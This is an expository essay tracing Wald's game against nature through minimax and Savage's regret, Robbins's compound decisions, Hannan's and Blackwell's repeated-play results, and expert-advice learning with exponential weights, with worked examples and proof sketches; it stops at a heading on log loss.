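# Learning Without a True Model: Adversarial Online Learning, Game-Theoretic Probability and Infra-Bayesian Regret as Heirs of Wald's Game Against Nature

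## What is a game against nature?

A game against nature is a model of decision under uncertainty. A person chooses an act, the world determines the circumstances, and the two together determine the person's loss. The model treats the world as a second player, Nature, so that the mathematics of two-person games applies to problems with no actual opponent. Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951) uses axioms to compare several criteria for playing such games.

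Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, worked out the theory between 1939 and 1950, before the title appeared. He wanted to know what an experimenter can guarantee without knowing which probability distribution generates the data. Later theories of learning from arbitrary sequences, of probability as betting, and of learning with sets of distributions all address that question, and each changes part of Wald's set-up.

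### Acts, states and risk

*From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli, 2011) lists four parts of a decision problem in Wald's sense: the acts open to the person, the possible states of the world, a loss for every pair of act and state, and an experiment whose results depend on the true state. *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1950) gives the example of a buyer who must accept or reject a batch of manufactured goods. The state is the unknown proportion p of defective units, and the buyer would rather accept the batch if p is below some threshold p₀. The loss is c₁(p − p₀) for accepting a bad batch, c₂(p₀ − p) for rejecting a good one, and zero for a correct decision. Inspecting every unit is too expensive, so the experiment is a test of a random sample.

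The buyer needs a decision function, which is a rule, fixed in advance, for what to do after every possible result, including whether to continue sampling. The option to continue arose from a practical problem. In early 1943, as Giocoli recounts, a US Navy captain complained that ordnance tests used up thousands of rounds when an experienced officer could often see the answer after a few hundred. By April, Wald had devised a test in which the experimenter, after each observation, accepts the hypothesis, rejects it or takes one more observation.

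The risk of a decision function (or rule) δ, written r(F, δ), is the expected loss plus the expected cost of experimentation when F is the true distribution of the data. "Expected" means averaged using the probabilities that F gives to the possible results. The risk depends on F, which is unknown, and each of two rules may have lower risk than the other for some F. Wald called a rule admissible if no other rule is at least as good for every F and better for some F. He compared two rules that use nine observations from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with variance 1 to decide whether its mean is below zero. One uses the sign of the sample average and the other uses the sign of the sample median. Their risks are equal when the true mean is so close to zero that either answer counts as correct, and the average has lower risk everywhere else, so the median rule is not admissible.

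The experimenter needs a further criterion to choose among the admissible rules. One option is to put a prior on the states, that is, a probability distribution over the candidates for F, and minimize the risk averaged over it, which gives a Bayes rule. The other is to minimize the largest risk a rule can incur, which gives the minimax rule. Wald thought that in many problems no prior exists or the experimenter does not know it, so he regarded the minimax rule as a reasonable solution. He still used priors as a mathematical tool, and Giocoli finds this use already in Wald's first paper on the subject, in 1939.

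### Mixed strategies and the minimax theorem

In a two-person zero-sum game, each player chooses a strategy without knowing the other's choice, and one pays the other an amount that depends on both choices. Suppose each player picks 1 or 2, and the payer owes one unit if the numbers differ and nothing if they match. The payer loses 1 if they have to reveal their choice first, and 0 if the opponent does, so the game has no settled value when the players don't randomize. With mixed strategies, each player chooses at random, using probabilities they set themselves. If either player chooses by tossing a fair coin, the payer's expected loss is 1/2 whatever the other player does.

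John von Neumann proved in 1928 that this happens in every such game with finitely many strategies. If L(f, g) is the expected payment when the payer mixes according to f and the opponent according to g, then

min over f of max over g of L(f, g) = max over g of min over f of L(f, g).

This is the minimax theorem. The left side is at least as large as the right because a player can only benefit from moving second and knowing the other's choice. The reverse inequality needs an argument about convex sets, sketched here. Each mixed strategy of the payer gives a list of expected losses, one for each pure (unmixed) strategy of the opponent. Because the payer may mix, the average of any two attainable lists is also attainable, so the lists form a convex set. Let v be the smallest worst-case expected loss the payer can achieve. Then no attainable list has all its entries below v. The lists with every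 entry below v form a second convex set, which does not meet the first, so a hyperplane separates the two. Its coefficients cannot be negative, because the entries of lists in the second set can be arbitrarily low. Scaled to sum to 1, the coefficients form a probability distribution over the opponent's strategies. Against that distribution, every strategy of the payer has an expected loss of at least v, so the opponent can guarantee at least v.

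So a probability distribution over the opponent's moves comes out of an argument that assumed none. Much of Wald's theory rests on this.

### Wald's correspondence, and a reservation

Wald's step was to read the statistical problem as a game of this kind.

| Two-person zero-sum game | Decision problem |
|---|---|
| Player 1 | Nature |
| Player 2 | Experimenter |
| Pure strategy of player 1 | True distribution F, from a given class Ω |
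| Pure strategy of player 2 | Decision function δ |
| Payment to player 1 | Risk r(F, δ) |
| Mixed strategy of player 1 | Prior over Ω |
| Best reply of player 2 to a mixed strategy | Bayes rule |
| Minimax strategy of player 2 | Minimax rule |
| Minimax strategy of player 1 | Least favourable prior |

The last entry is the prior under which the experimenter's best response does worst. Von Neumann's theorem covers finite games, but Ω and the set of decision functions are usually infinite. Wald therefore spent a chapter extending the theorem. He showed that the two sides of the equation are still equal under assumptions that include a bounded loss and a compact set of final decisions (roughly, one that finitely many decisions can approximate as closely as one likes). In the encyclopedia entry *Statistical game*, Lyapunov notes that this equality is useful in practice because the right-hand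 side is often easier to calculate and leads to the optimal rule.

Wald acknowledged a gap in the analogy. The experimenter wants the risk to be small, but "we can hardly say that Nature wishes to maximize" it. His first reply was that, since the experimenter does not know Nature's choice, it is perhaps not unreasonable to behave as if Nature were hostile. This is weak, because ignorance of a choice is no evidence about the motive behind it. Still, if a rule has risk at most v for every F in Ω, that bound holds whether Nature is hostile, indifferent or kind. Hostility would affect how often the experimenter does better than the bound.

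Wald's second reply is historically more important. He wrote that even a reader who rejects the pessimistic attitude needs the theory of games, because it leads to theorems about which decision functions are worth considering.

### Why a minimax rule is usually a Bayes rule

The first of these theorems links the two ways of choosing a rule. Let δ₀ be a minimax rule with worst-case risk v, and let ξ₀ be a least favourable prior. By the minimax theorem, the smallest average risk that any rule attains under ξ₀ is also v. The average risk of δ₀ under ξ₀ is therefore at least v, and it is at most v because the risk of δ₀ never exceeds v. It therefore equals v, the smallest attainable value, so δ₀ is a Bayes rule for ξ₀. The prior ξ₀ must also put all its weight on distributions where the risk of δ₀ equals v, since otherwise the average would be lower.

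The word "usually" is needed because Wald assumed that Ω is compact to prove that a least favourable prior exists, although a minimax rule exists under fairly general assumptions. Compactness fails even in simple cases. *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1949), an article with the same title as his later book, gives the example of all normal distributions with variance 1, whose means are unbounded. Without compactness, a minimax rule is still a Bayes rule in what Wald called the wide sense, meaning that for some sequence of priors its average risk gets arbitrarily close to the lowest attainable. A familiar example is the sample average as an estimate of a normal mean under squared error. It is minimax but not Bayes for any single prior, though it is a limit of Bayes rules for increasingly wide priors.

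Statisticians still find minimax rules this way. *Bayesimax Theory* (2025) gives sufficient conditions for it, with a compact set of priors and a risk that is convex in the decision rule. *Selecting the Best Arm in One-Shot Multi-Arm RCTs* (2025) studies the choice among J treatments after a single randomized trial. In that problem, some least favourable prior needs at most J points of support, which reduces an infinite search to a small one. *When is statistical evidence strong enough?* (2026) applies Wald's theorems to how much data is worth collecting before a policy decision. A least favourable prior there can be chosen to be symmetric between benefit and harm, because if one leans towards benefit, its mirror image is just as unfavourable, and the average of the two is at least as bad for the experimenter.

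### Complete classes

A class of decision functions is complete if, for every rule outside it, some rule inside is at least as good for every F and better for some F. An experimenter who judges rules only by their risk functions can then ignore all rules outside the class. Wald proved that, under general conditions, the Bayes rules in the wide sense form a complete class relative to the rules with bounded risk, and that the ordinary Bayes rules suffice if Ω is compact.

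The proof starts with any rule δ₀ that has bounded risk and is not a Bayes rule in the wide sense, and defines a new game by subtracting its risk r(F, δ₀) from the loss at every F. In the new game δ₀ has risk zero everywhere, so the minimax rule of that game, δ₁, has risk at most zero everywhere. In the original game, this means that r(F, δ₁) ≤ r(F, δ₀) for every F. As a minimax rule, δ₁ is a Bayes rule in the wide sense, and it remains one for the original losses because the amount subtracted does not depend on the experimenter's choice. If δ₁ and δ₀ had equal risk at every F, δ₀ would be a Bayes rule in the wide sense too, contrary to assumption. So δ₁ has strictly lower risk than δ₀ for at least one F.

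The hostile opponent is a device for constructing δ₁, and the argument does not depend on what Nature wants. In the simplest case, with two candidate distributions and a fixed number of observations, the complete class consists of the rules that take the ratio of the data's probabilities under the two candidates and decide by whether it passes some threshold. Each threshold corresponds to a prior. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) restates the general result that, under conditions of compactness and continuity, every admissible rule is a Bayes rule for some prior or a limit of Bayes rules. Someone who refuses to use a prior but follows an admissible rule will therefore still act as if guided by a prior or a limit of priors. The theorem does not establish which prior to adopt, or that any of them is true.

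### Savage's regret

The altered stakes in Wald's proof measure loss from a benchmark. Leonard Savage, a statistician then at the University of Chicago, made a benchmark part of the decision rule itself. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he proposed counting, in each state, only how much more the person loses than they would have lost with the best available act for that state. This difference is usually called regret, but Savage avoided the word as "charged with emotion" and used "loss" instead. The minimax regret rule minimizes the largest regret across states.

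Suppose a stallholder can hire a tent for the day (act A) or go without (act B).

| Act | Loss in rain | Loss in sun | Regret in rain | Regret in sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Under the minimax loss rule, the stallholder chooses A, because its worst-case loss is 5 and B's is 6. Mixing the two actions does not lower the worst-case loss. Playing A with probability p gives an expected loss of 6 − p in rain and 4p in sun. The loss in rain is always larger, and it is smallest at p = 1. The least favourable prior assigns probability 1 to rain.

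Minimising the largest regret instead of the largest loss reverses the choice between A and B. The best act loses 5 in rain and 0 in sun, and subtracting these from each act's losses gives the regrets in the two right-hand columns. Among pure acts, the stallholder now chooses B, whose largest regret is 1, compared with 4 for A. Mixing the two acts does better. If the stallholder chooses A with probability p, the expected regret is 1 − p in rain and 4p in sun. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at p = 0.2, where both are 0.8. On Nature's side, let q be the prior probability of rain. The average regret is then 4(1 − q) for A and q for B. The smaller of these is largest at q = 0.8, where both are 0.8. The two sides therefore have the same value, as the minimax theorem requires.

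The example also shows that a Bayes rule need not be minimax, even when the minimax rule is Bayes against the same prior. Against a prior that gives rain probability 0.8, A, B and every mixture of them have the same average regret, so all are Bayes rules, but only the mixture that puts probability 0.2 on A is minimax.

Savage's main complaint against minimax loss was that it can lead a person to disregard evidence. He imagined someone with a ladder that may be defective, where a new ladder costs 1 unit whether or not the old one is sound, and a fall is a loss of 10. An owner who minimizes the worst expected loss throws the ladder away however many tests suggest that it is sound, because any reliance on a fallible test raises the expected loss above 1 if the ladder is defective. Similarly, suppose the stallholder has a free forecast that is right nine times in ten, whatever the weather. Hiring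 the tent only after a forecast of rain gives an expected loss of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 6 = 5.1 in rain, more than the 5 from always hiring it, so a stallholder who minimizes the worst expected loss ignores the forecast and always hires the tent. A stallholder who minimizes the worst expected regret benefits from the forecast. The best rule is then to go without the tent after a forecast of sun and to hire it with probability 10/13 after a forecast of rain, which reduces the worst expected regret from 0.8 to 4/13, about 0.31.

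Wald stated the minimax rule in terms of loss rather than regret, but the two coincide in the problems he regarded as typical, where every state has a correct decision with zero loss. Savage blamed the confusion between loss and regret for the complaint that the minimax rule assumes a malevolent Nature.

Minimax regret has its own problem, which Herman Chernoff pointed out: adding an option can change the choice among the old ones. If the stallholder is also offered an act C that loses 1 in rain and 30 in sun, the lowest possible loss in rain becomes 1, so A has a regret of 4 in both states and B has a regret of 5 in rain and 0 in sun. The minimax regret rule gave B a probability of 0.8 before C was added. It now requires A with certainty, even though it never uses C. Savage conceded that this is absurd in a rule for finding the best act, but replied that nobody claimed minimax regret was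 such a rule, and that it was a rule of thumb for cases with no clear notion of "best".

Another objection concerns estimation. A person observes how many of n tosses of a coin land heads and estimates the chance p of heads, with squared error as the loss. The minimax estimate pulls the observed frequency slightly towards 1/2. With n = 10,000, the plain frequency has a worst-case risk only 2 per cent higher, and it does better whenever p is more than about 0.07 away from 1/2. At p = 0.9 its risk is little more than a third of the minimax figure. This happens because the least favourable prior is a bell-shaped distribution around 1/2 with a standard deviation of about 0.05, and few people would hold such an opinion about an unfamiliar coin. Savage therefore defended the rule only for problems in which the minimax value is small, as it often is when observations are cheap. In the preface to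 the second edition, dated 1971, Savage dropped even this limited defence and listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics.

### What stays probabilistic

In Wald's theory, Nature moves only once, by choosing a distribution F, and chance then generates the data according to F. Wald held that every statistical problem specifies a class Ω to which the true F belongs. This class may be large, for instance all sequences of independent draws from one unknown distribution, or all sequences of independent draws of any kind, but in most problems it excludes some distributions. If Ω contained every distribution over sequences, including those that fix each observation in advance, any past would be compatible with any future, and the data would be of no use.

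Realizability is the assumption that the learner's class contains a true hypothesis. Wald's theory makes this assumption by requiring F to be in Ω. The least favourable prior need not be true, since the bound on risk holds for each F in Ω separately. If an experimenter allows only for independent tosses with an unknown bias, and the coin instead alternates strictly between heads and tails, the theory provides no guarantee.

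One option is to drop the distribution and judge the learner by hindsight regret, which is its total loss on the outcomes that occurred minus that of the best fixed expert, or source of advice. Another is to keep probabilities but make them less precise. A credal set is a nonempty closed convex set of probability distributions, used when no single distribution is justified. With two outcomes, it is an interval of probabilities for one of them. If the stallholder can say only that the chance of rain is between 0.3 and 0.6, the largest expected loss is 4.6 for A and 3.6 for B, so the cautious choice is B. The calculation becomes Bayesian if the interval shrinks to a point. Widening the interval to run from 0 to 1 gives minimax loss again, which selects A.

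Wald's Ω is a list of candidates, one of which is true and stays true. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), a hypothesis instead assigns to each action a credal set of outcome distributions, and Nature may pick a different member of the set in every round. The learner's class must still contain a true hypothesis, so realizability is still assumed, but success is now measured by maximin regret, the shortfall against what the learner could guarantee if it knew that hypothesis. This form of realizability is easier to satisfy than one where each hypothesis is a single distribution, because then one of them must be exactly right. The hypothesis that the chance of rain is between 0.3 and 0.6, for example, is true as long as each day's chance stays within those limits, however it moves from day to day.

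## How did one game against nature become a repeated game?

Wald's experimenter faces a single decision problem. Herbert Robbins, a statistician at the University of North Carolina, kept Wald's losses and risks but asked in 1951 what changes when a person must decide many separate problems of the same form. His student James Hannan later studied problems that arrive one at a time and proved a guarantee that holds for any sequence of moves by Nature.

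### Robbins's compound decision problem

Suppose a statistician has n independent observations, each from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of either +1 or −1. The statistician must decide which mean each observation's distribution has, and the loss is the fraction of wrong answers. The means need not be related to one another.

The minimax rule is to answer +1 if the observation is positive and −1 if it is negative. The answer is wrong with probability Φ(−1) = 0.159, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. A larger n does not lower this probability, because if Nature tosses a fair coin for each mean, the other observations carry no information about that mean, and no rule can have an average error below 15.9 per cent.

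Now suppose that 10 per cent of the means are +1 and the statistician knows this. For an observation x, +1 is the more probable answer if

0.1 × exp(−(x − 1)²/2) > 0.9 × exp(−(x + 1)²/2).

This simplifies to exp(2x) > 9, or x > ½ ln 9 ≈ 1.10. With that cutoff, the rule errs on a mean of +1 with probability Φ(0.10) ≈ 0.54 and on a mean of −1 with probability 1 − Φ(2.10) ≈ 0.018. The overall error rate is 0.1 × 0.54 + 0.9 × 0.018, or about 7.0 per cent. For 1,000 observations the expected numbers of errors are:

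| Rule | Among 100 means of +1 | Among 900 means of −1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff at 0 (minimax) | 16 | 143 | 159 |
| Cutoff at 1.10 | 54 | 16 | 70 |

The total falls by more than half, although the rule now gets most of the +1 cases wrong. Someone who cared about one particular case rather than the average might reasonably object.

Robbins saw that the statistician need not know the proportion in advance, because it can be estimated from the pooled data. If a proportion p of the means are +1, the average observation should be close to p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so adding one to the average and halving the result gives an estimate of p. With 1,000 observations, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.016. If p is 0.1 and the estimate is 0.116, the cutoff moves to 1.02 and the error rate rises only from 7.01 to 7.04 per cent.

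When exactly half the means are +1, the best cutoff is 0, and any error in the estimate moves the cutoff away from it. With 1,000 observations, this raises the error rate from 15.87 to about 15.88 per cent, so Robbins's rule is not minimax. The excess tends to zero as n grows, however, and for every other proportion the limiting error rate is below the minimax rate. Robbins called such a rule asymptotically subminimax.

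The proportion p serves as a prior here, but it is only a count of the actual means. Nobody has to believe that chance produced them. If there are enough similar problems to pool, this answers one complaint about Bayes rules, that the prior has no source.

### From a set of problems to a sequence

Hannan had come across the idea of pooling before he met Robbins. He recalled in *A Conversation with James Hannan* (Gilliland and Ramamoorthi, 2010) that a lecturer at the University of Michigan used to rattle the coins in his pocket at each class and challenge the students to estimate what was there. Hannan wondered how to combine the information from different days and took the question to Robbins. Robbins could solve it when all the data were available before any decision, but thought it harder if each decision had to rely only on the data up to that point.

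Hannan published his solution in 1957 in "Approximation to Bayes Risk in Repeated Play". He replaced the noisy observations with a game that the learner and Nature play repeatedly. The learner knows the losses and sees Nature's move after each round. *Repetitive Play of an Unknown Game Against Nature* (Subert, 1967) describes the aim as bringing the average loss down to the least that a player could expect in a single round if Nature picked its move at random, in the proportions that have actually occurred.

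That benchmark is the average loss of the best fixed action on the actual sequence, so the learner's shortfall is hindsight regret. This benchmark is less demanding than Savage's, which uses the best act for each state. An example is matching pennies, used above to illustrate mixed strategies, with the learner now as payer and the moves labeled 0 and 1. The best act for each round loses nothing, and no learner can come close to that if Nature tosses a fair coin. The best fixed action loses only on the rarer of Nature's two moves, so its average loss is at most 1/2.

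### Why playing against the past fails

An obvious strategy is to estimate the frequencies of Nature's moves from the past and choose the best action against them. Hannan had done something similar as an army meteorologist in wartime China, where his station searched old records for days like the current one and forecast the weather that had usually followed. In matching pennies, this strategy means playing Nature's more frequent past move and tossing a coin if there is a tie.

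Suppose Nature plays 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. In odd rounds the past is tied, so the learner guesses at random and loses 1/2 on average. In even rounds 0 is one ahead, so the learner plays 0, Nature plays 1 and the learner loses 1. The learner's average loss is 3/4, while either fixed action loses 1/2. Li (2008), in *Strategies in Repeated Games*, shows that the learner's total loss exceeds that of the better fixed action by exactly 1/2 for each tie, apart from a possible difference of 1/2 at the end. The alternating sequence is the worst case because it produces a tie every second round. A learner who breaks ties by a fixed rule can do even worse. In an example from Lerche (2013), in *The Blackwell Prediction for 0−1 Sequences and a Generalization*, such a learner predicts the first digit of an alternating sequence correctly and every later one wrongly.

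Any deterministic strategy can be made to lose every round, because someone who knows it can work out each move and choose the opposite. On the same sequence, the best fixed action loses at most half the rounds. The learner therefore has to randomize, as in von Neumann's theorem, but must also follow the frequencies of Nature's moves if Nature favours one of them.

### Hannan's random smoothing

Hannan fixed this by adding random noise to the past frequencies before choosing the best response. In a simplified version for a known number of rounds T, let D be the number of times Nature has played 1 minus the number of times it has played 0. Before each round the learner draws U uniformly between −M and M, and plays 1 if D + U is positive. When D is between −M and M, the probability of playing 1 is ½ + D/(2M), so a small lead changes the probability only slightly instead of determining the learner's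 move.

The proof uses an imaginary learner who includes Nature's current move in the count before choosing. Without noise, this learner never does worse than the best fixed action. If this holds after t − 1 rounds, the learner has lost no more up to that point than the action that will lead after round t. It plays that action in round t, so the claim still holds after t rounds.

Noise costs the imaginary learner something, because U acts as a head start for one of the actions. The head start has an average size of M/2 and favours the worse action half the time, so its expected cost is at most M/4. The real learner lags one move behind. But one extra move shifts the probability of playing 1 by at most 1/(2M), so the lag costs at most T/(2M) over the whole game. Altogether,

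expected regret ≤ M/4 + T/(2M).

The lag causes large regret if there is too little noise, but too much noise makes the learner disregard useful evidence. Setting M = √T gives a regret bound of 0.75√T. Over 10,000 rounds the bound is 75, less than 1 per cent of the rounds. On the alternating sequence the regret is 25, compared with 2,500 without the noise.

Hannan's own theorems cover finite games in general and do not require the learner to know T. The noise in the counts grows in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds so far, and average regret shrinks as 1/√T. Li describes a later variant by Dennis Gilliland that achieves the same rate in matching pennies without an explicit noise term. Before each round, the learner randomly samples Nature's past moves with replacement, drawing as many as Nature has made so far, and plays the most common move in the sample. The sampling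 error supplies noise of roughly the right size.

A strategy is Hannan-consistent if the limit superior of its average regret is at most zero, however Nature chooses its moves. The name may come from *A General Class of Adaptive Strategies* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 1999). A Hannan-consistent learner can still have large losses and miss patterns. On the alternating sequence, it may keep losing half the time, even though the sequence is perfectly predictable. Li discusses a more demanding benchmark that allows the best response to depend on Nature's previous move. On the alternating sequence, this benchmark has zero loss from the second round on.

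### Blackwell's approachability theorem

David Blackwell reached the same guarantee by a different method. *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs* (Blackwell, 1956) considers games in which each round yields a list of numbers instead of one. The player has a target set S for the average list, and S is approachable if the player has a strategy that makes the distance between the average and S shrink to zero, whatever the opponent does.

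The theorem states that a closed convex set S is approachable if and only if, for every mixed strategy of the opponent, the player has a mixed reply whose expected payoff lies in S. When payoffs are single numbers and the target is "at least c", von Neumann's theorem then provides one mixed strategy that works against every opponent. When payoffs are lists of numbers, there may be no such strategy. Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan (2010), in *Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent*, give the example of two players who choose numbers x and y between 0 and 1, with payoff (x, y) and a target set where the two coordinates are equal. A player who knows y can copy it, but no fixed x equals every y. If the game is repeated, the player can adjust x until the averages agree.

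In Blackwell's strategy, if the average payoff lies outside S, the player finds the nearest point of S and draws a boundary through it, at right angles to the line from the average to that point. All of S lies on the far side. The minimax theorem guarantees a mixed action whose expected payoff also lies on the far side or on the boundary, whatever the opponent does. Each such payoff pulls the average towards S.

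Hannan's result follows if the list has one entry for each of the learner's K actions, equal to the learner's loss in the round minus the loss that action would have incurred. The target is the set of lists with no positive entry. The theorem's condition holds because a learner who knew Nature's mixed strategy could play the best response to it and have no positive expected regret. The target is therefore approachable, and all the average regrets fall to zero or below.

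The strategy in this case is to play each action k with probability proportional to Rₖ, the total regret so far for not having played k, with negative values replaced by zero. Hart and Mas-Colell call this rule regret-matching. The learner's expected loss is then the average of the actions' losses weighted by Rₖ, so the next round's regrets, weighted in the same way, have an expected sum of zero. The cross terms therefore vanish on average when the squares of the Rₖ are added up after the round. Since the action played adds no regret, the sum of squares grows by at most K − 1 per round in expectation. After T rounds its expected value is at most (K − 1)T, so the expected value of the largest regret is at most √((K − 1)T). In matching pennies, where K = 2, this bound is 100 rounds out of 10,000.

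Lerche's slides show the rule for matching pennies as a picture. The horizontal axis is the fraction of ones so far, the vertical axis is the fraction of correct predictions, and the diagonals divide the unit square into four triangles. The target is the top triangle, where the learner is right at least as often as the more frequent digit occurs. The learner predicts 0 in the left triangle and 1 in the right. It randomizes only in the bottom triangle, where it has been right less often than it would have been by always predicting 0 or always predicting 1. There, a line from the centre of the square through the current point meets the bottom edge at some number between 0 and 1, and the learner predicts 1 with that probability.

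Blackwell's paper reached the journal in September 1954 and appeared in March 1956. He applied the theorem to repeated play in "Controlled random walks", which the Celebratio Mathematica bibliography lists among the papers of the September 1954 Amsterdam congress, printed in 1956. Hannan's paper came out a year later, but he recalled telling Blackwell his results before Blackwell saw the connection, and that Blackwell was said to have acknowledged Hannan's priority. *Learning and Information in Stochastic Networks and Queues* (2021) derives the result from Blackwell's theorem but calls it the Hannan–Gaddum theorem. Jerry Gaddum, a geometer at Michigan State University, began the work with Hannan but dropped out when it became too general for his taste.

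Abernethy and colleagues later showed that the connection also holds in the other direction. A low-regret method for choosing points in a convex set under linear losses can be used to build an approachability strategy, so neither theory is stronger than the other in that setting.

### What "Nature" means

Subert complained that writers used "game against Nature" in various senses. The sense makes a difference to what the learner has to do.

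In one version, Nature draws each move independently from a fixed but unknown distribution. Robbins called this version empirical Bayes and studied it in parallel with the compound problem. Playing against the past is good enough here. If Nature tosses a fair coin 10,000 times, the counts are tied about 80 times on average, and the excess loss by Li's formula is about 40 rounds. If the coin is biased, the ties eventually stop.

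Subert defined Nature as a player who arbitrarily picks the whole sequence before play begins, which makes it an oblivious opponent. It may choose the alternating sequence that defeats playing against the past, but it cannot respond to the learner. Under this assumption, Subert proved that a learner can make its average loss converge in probability to Hannan's benchmark, even if it is told only the loss of each round and knows neither Nature's moves nor the rules of the game. The learner occasionally makes a test play, with an action chosen at random, and otherwise plays the action with the lowest total loss in past tests. The tests become rarer but never stop.

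An adaptive opponent may respond to the learner's past moves. If it can see the results of Subert's test plays, it can work out the learner's choice for the next ordinary round and make the learner lose almost every time in matching pennies. Hannan's method can also fail if the learner draws the noise only once and keeps it for the whole game. Li constructs an opponent that repeats a move until the learner matches it and then switches. With positive probability, the learner loses at least three-fifths of the rounds in the long run, so the average regret is at least 1/10. Against an oblivious opponent, drawing the noise only once would not increase the expected loss.

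Fresh noise in every round solves this problem because past moves then carry no information about the next draw. The bound on the sum of expected losses therefore holds for whatever sequence the opponent produces. As Hannan pointed out, this makes the opponent's motives irrelevant, as they are to Wald's bound. However, the bound still compares the learner's losses with those of a fixed action on the moves that Nature actually made. An adaptive Nature might have moved differently if the learner had played that action throughout, and policy regret accounts for this.

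### Rediscovery in the 1990s

For decades few people outside Hannan's circle knew the details of his paper. Gilliland and Ramamoorthi blame its cryptic style and notation. They identify two later methods as unrecognized versions of his strategy. Feder, Merhav and Gutman's 1992 method predicts individual sequences, and Foster and Vohra's 1993 method chooses among forecasters. In 2006 the *New York Times* used Hannan as an example of a scientist whose discoveries others had rediscovered, but misspelled his name as James Hanna.

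In the 1990s, computer scientists took up the problem in online learning, where a program must make predictions while the data are still arriving. The experts in this work, which may be other programs, correspond to Hannan's actions. Hart and Mas-Colell list Littlestone and Warmuth (1994), Auer and colleagues (1995) and Freund and Schapire (1999) in this line of research. The method most closely associated with it, exponential weights, also smooths the choice of the best past performer, but does so by giving each expert a weight that falls exponentially with its past losses.

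## What can a predictor guarantee against any sequence of outcomes?

Hannan's and Blackwell's learners chose among a few fixed actions. In prediction with expert advice, the learner combines forecasts from N experts, which may be people, programs or statistical models. *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2006) credits this framework to papers from the late 1980s and early 1990s by De Santis, Markowski and Wegman, by Littlestone and Warmuth, and by Vladimir Vovk.

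### Prediction with expert advice

Each round has four steps.

1. Every expert announces a prediction.
2. The learner announces a prediction.
3. Nature reveals the outcome.
4. The learner and every expert incur a loss that depends on their prediction and the outcome.

Hindsight regret is now the learner's total loss minus that of the best expert. As in Hannan's game, the goal is for regret per round to tend to zero, whatever the outcomes and the experts' advice.

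Wald's risk is undefined without a distribution that generates the data, so the experts serve as the baseline instead. They may be black boxes, or they may be the members of a statistical model, each of which is the best predictor for one state of the world. In the second case, low regret means that the learner does almost as well as the member that best fits the actual data, even if none of the members is true.

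In the easiest case, predictions are yes-or-no and one expert is never wrong, though the learner doesn't know which one. The learner can follow the majority of the experts who have made no mistakes so far. Each time the learner is wrong, at least half of those experts drop out, so with ten experts the learner makes at most three mistakes. Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2026), in *Online Universal Learning from Information-theoretic Perspective*, compare this with following any one of the experts who have made no mistakes, which may rule out only one expert at a time and so lead to as many as nine mistakes.

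Both methods fail if the best expert makes even one mistake. A more robust learner gives each expert a starting weight of 1, halves that weight after each mistake instead of dropping the expert, and follows the weighted majority. Whenever the learner is wrong, at least half of the total weight was on the wrong side, so the total falls by at least a quarter. If the best expert makes m mistakes, its weight is 2⁻ᵐ, and the total can't be less than this. The learner therefore makes at most 2.41 × (m + log₂ N) mistakes. With ten experts, the best of whom is wrong 100 times, the learner makes at most 248 mistakes.

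No deterministic learner can reduce the factor of 2.41 below 2. As in matching pennies, Nature can make such a learner lose every round, while the better of two experts who always make opposite predictions loses at most half the rounds. To get a factor of 1, the learner has to average the experts' predictions or choose among them at random.

### Exponential weights

Suppose the predictions are numbers between 0 and 1 and the loss is convex, meaning the loss of an average of several predictions is never more than the average of their losses. The exponential weights method has one parameter, a positive number η called the learning rate.

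1. Give every expert a weight of 1.
2. In each round, predict the weighted average of the experts' predictions.
3. After the outcome, multiply each expert's weight by exp(−η × the expert's loss in that round).

An expert with total loss L therefore has weight exp(−ηL). For every sequence of outcomes and advice,

regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The proof tracks the total weight W, which starts at N. Let L* be the total loss of the best expert and L the total loss of the learner. At the end W is at least the weight of the best expert, exp(−ηL*), so over the whole game

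change in ln W ≥ −ηL* − ln N.

The other half of the proof shows that W must fall when the learner incurs losses. In one round, W is multiplied by the average of exp(−ηX), where X is the loss of an expert picked at random in proportion to the current weights. A lemma of Hoeffding's states that, for any random X between 0 and 1, the logarithm of this average is at most −η × (the mean of X) + η²/8. It holds because the second derivative of the logarithm with respect to η is the variance of a quantity between 0 and 1, which cannot exceed 1/4. By convexity, the mean of X is at least the learner's own loss. Summing over the rounds gives

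change in ln W ≤ −ηL + η²T/8.

Together, the two inequalities give −ηL* − ln N ≤ −ηL + η²T/8. Dividing by η and rearranging gives the bound on L − L*.

The first term of the bound is large if η is small, because the learner is then slow to move weight to the best expert. The second is large if η is large, because the learner then overreacts to single rounds. The terms are equal, and their sum is smallest, at η = √(8 ln N/T), which gives

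regret ≤ √((T/2) ln N).

For N = 10 and T = 1,000, ln N is 2.30 and the best η is 0.136. Each term of the bound is then about 17, so the regret is at most 34, or 0.034 per round. With this η, an expert whose total loss is 10 higher than another's has about a quarter of the other's weight. With 100,000 rounds and the best η for that many rounds, the bound is 339, or 0.0034 per round.

The number of experts matters little because it affects the bound only through its logarithm. Going from ten experts to a million raises the bound for 1,000 rounds from 34 to 83. Blackwell's method has a bound of √((K − 1)T), which is 95 for ten actions. For a million actions, that bound is far above 1,000 and therefore useless, since regret over 1,000 rounds cannot exceed 1,000.

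The best η depends on T, but a learner who doesn't know T can use √(8 ln N/t) in round t. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that this roughly doubles the bound, to 68 in the example. They also prove a better bound for learners who know in advance that the best expert's total loss, L*, will be small. With a suitable η, their regret is at most √(2L* ln N) + ln N. If L* is 20 in the example, this bound is 12 instead of 34.

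If the learner cannot average predictions, as when it must choose one of two roads, it can pick an expert at random in proportion to the weights. The same bound holds for the sum of the expected losses, even against an adaptive opponent, because the learner makes a fresh draw in every round, as in Hannan's method. The actual loss may be higher by chance, but the probability that it exceeds the sum of the expected losses by more than 48 in 1,000 rounds is at most 1 per cent.

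### Log loss and the Bayesian mixture

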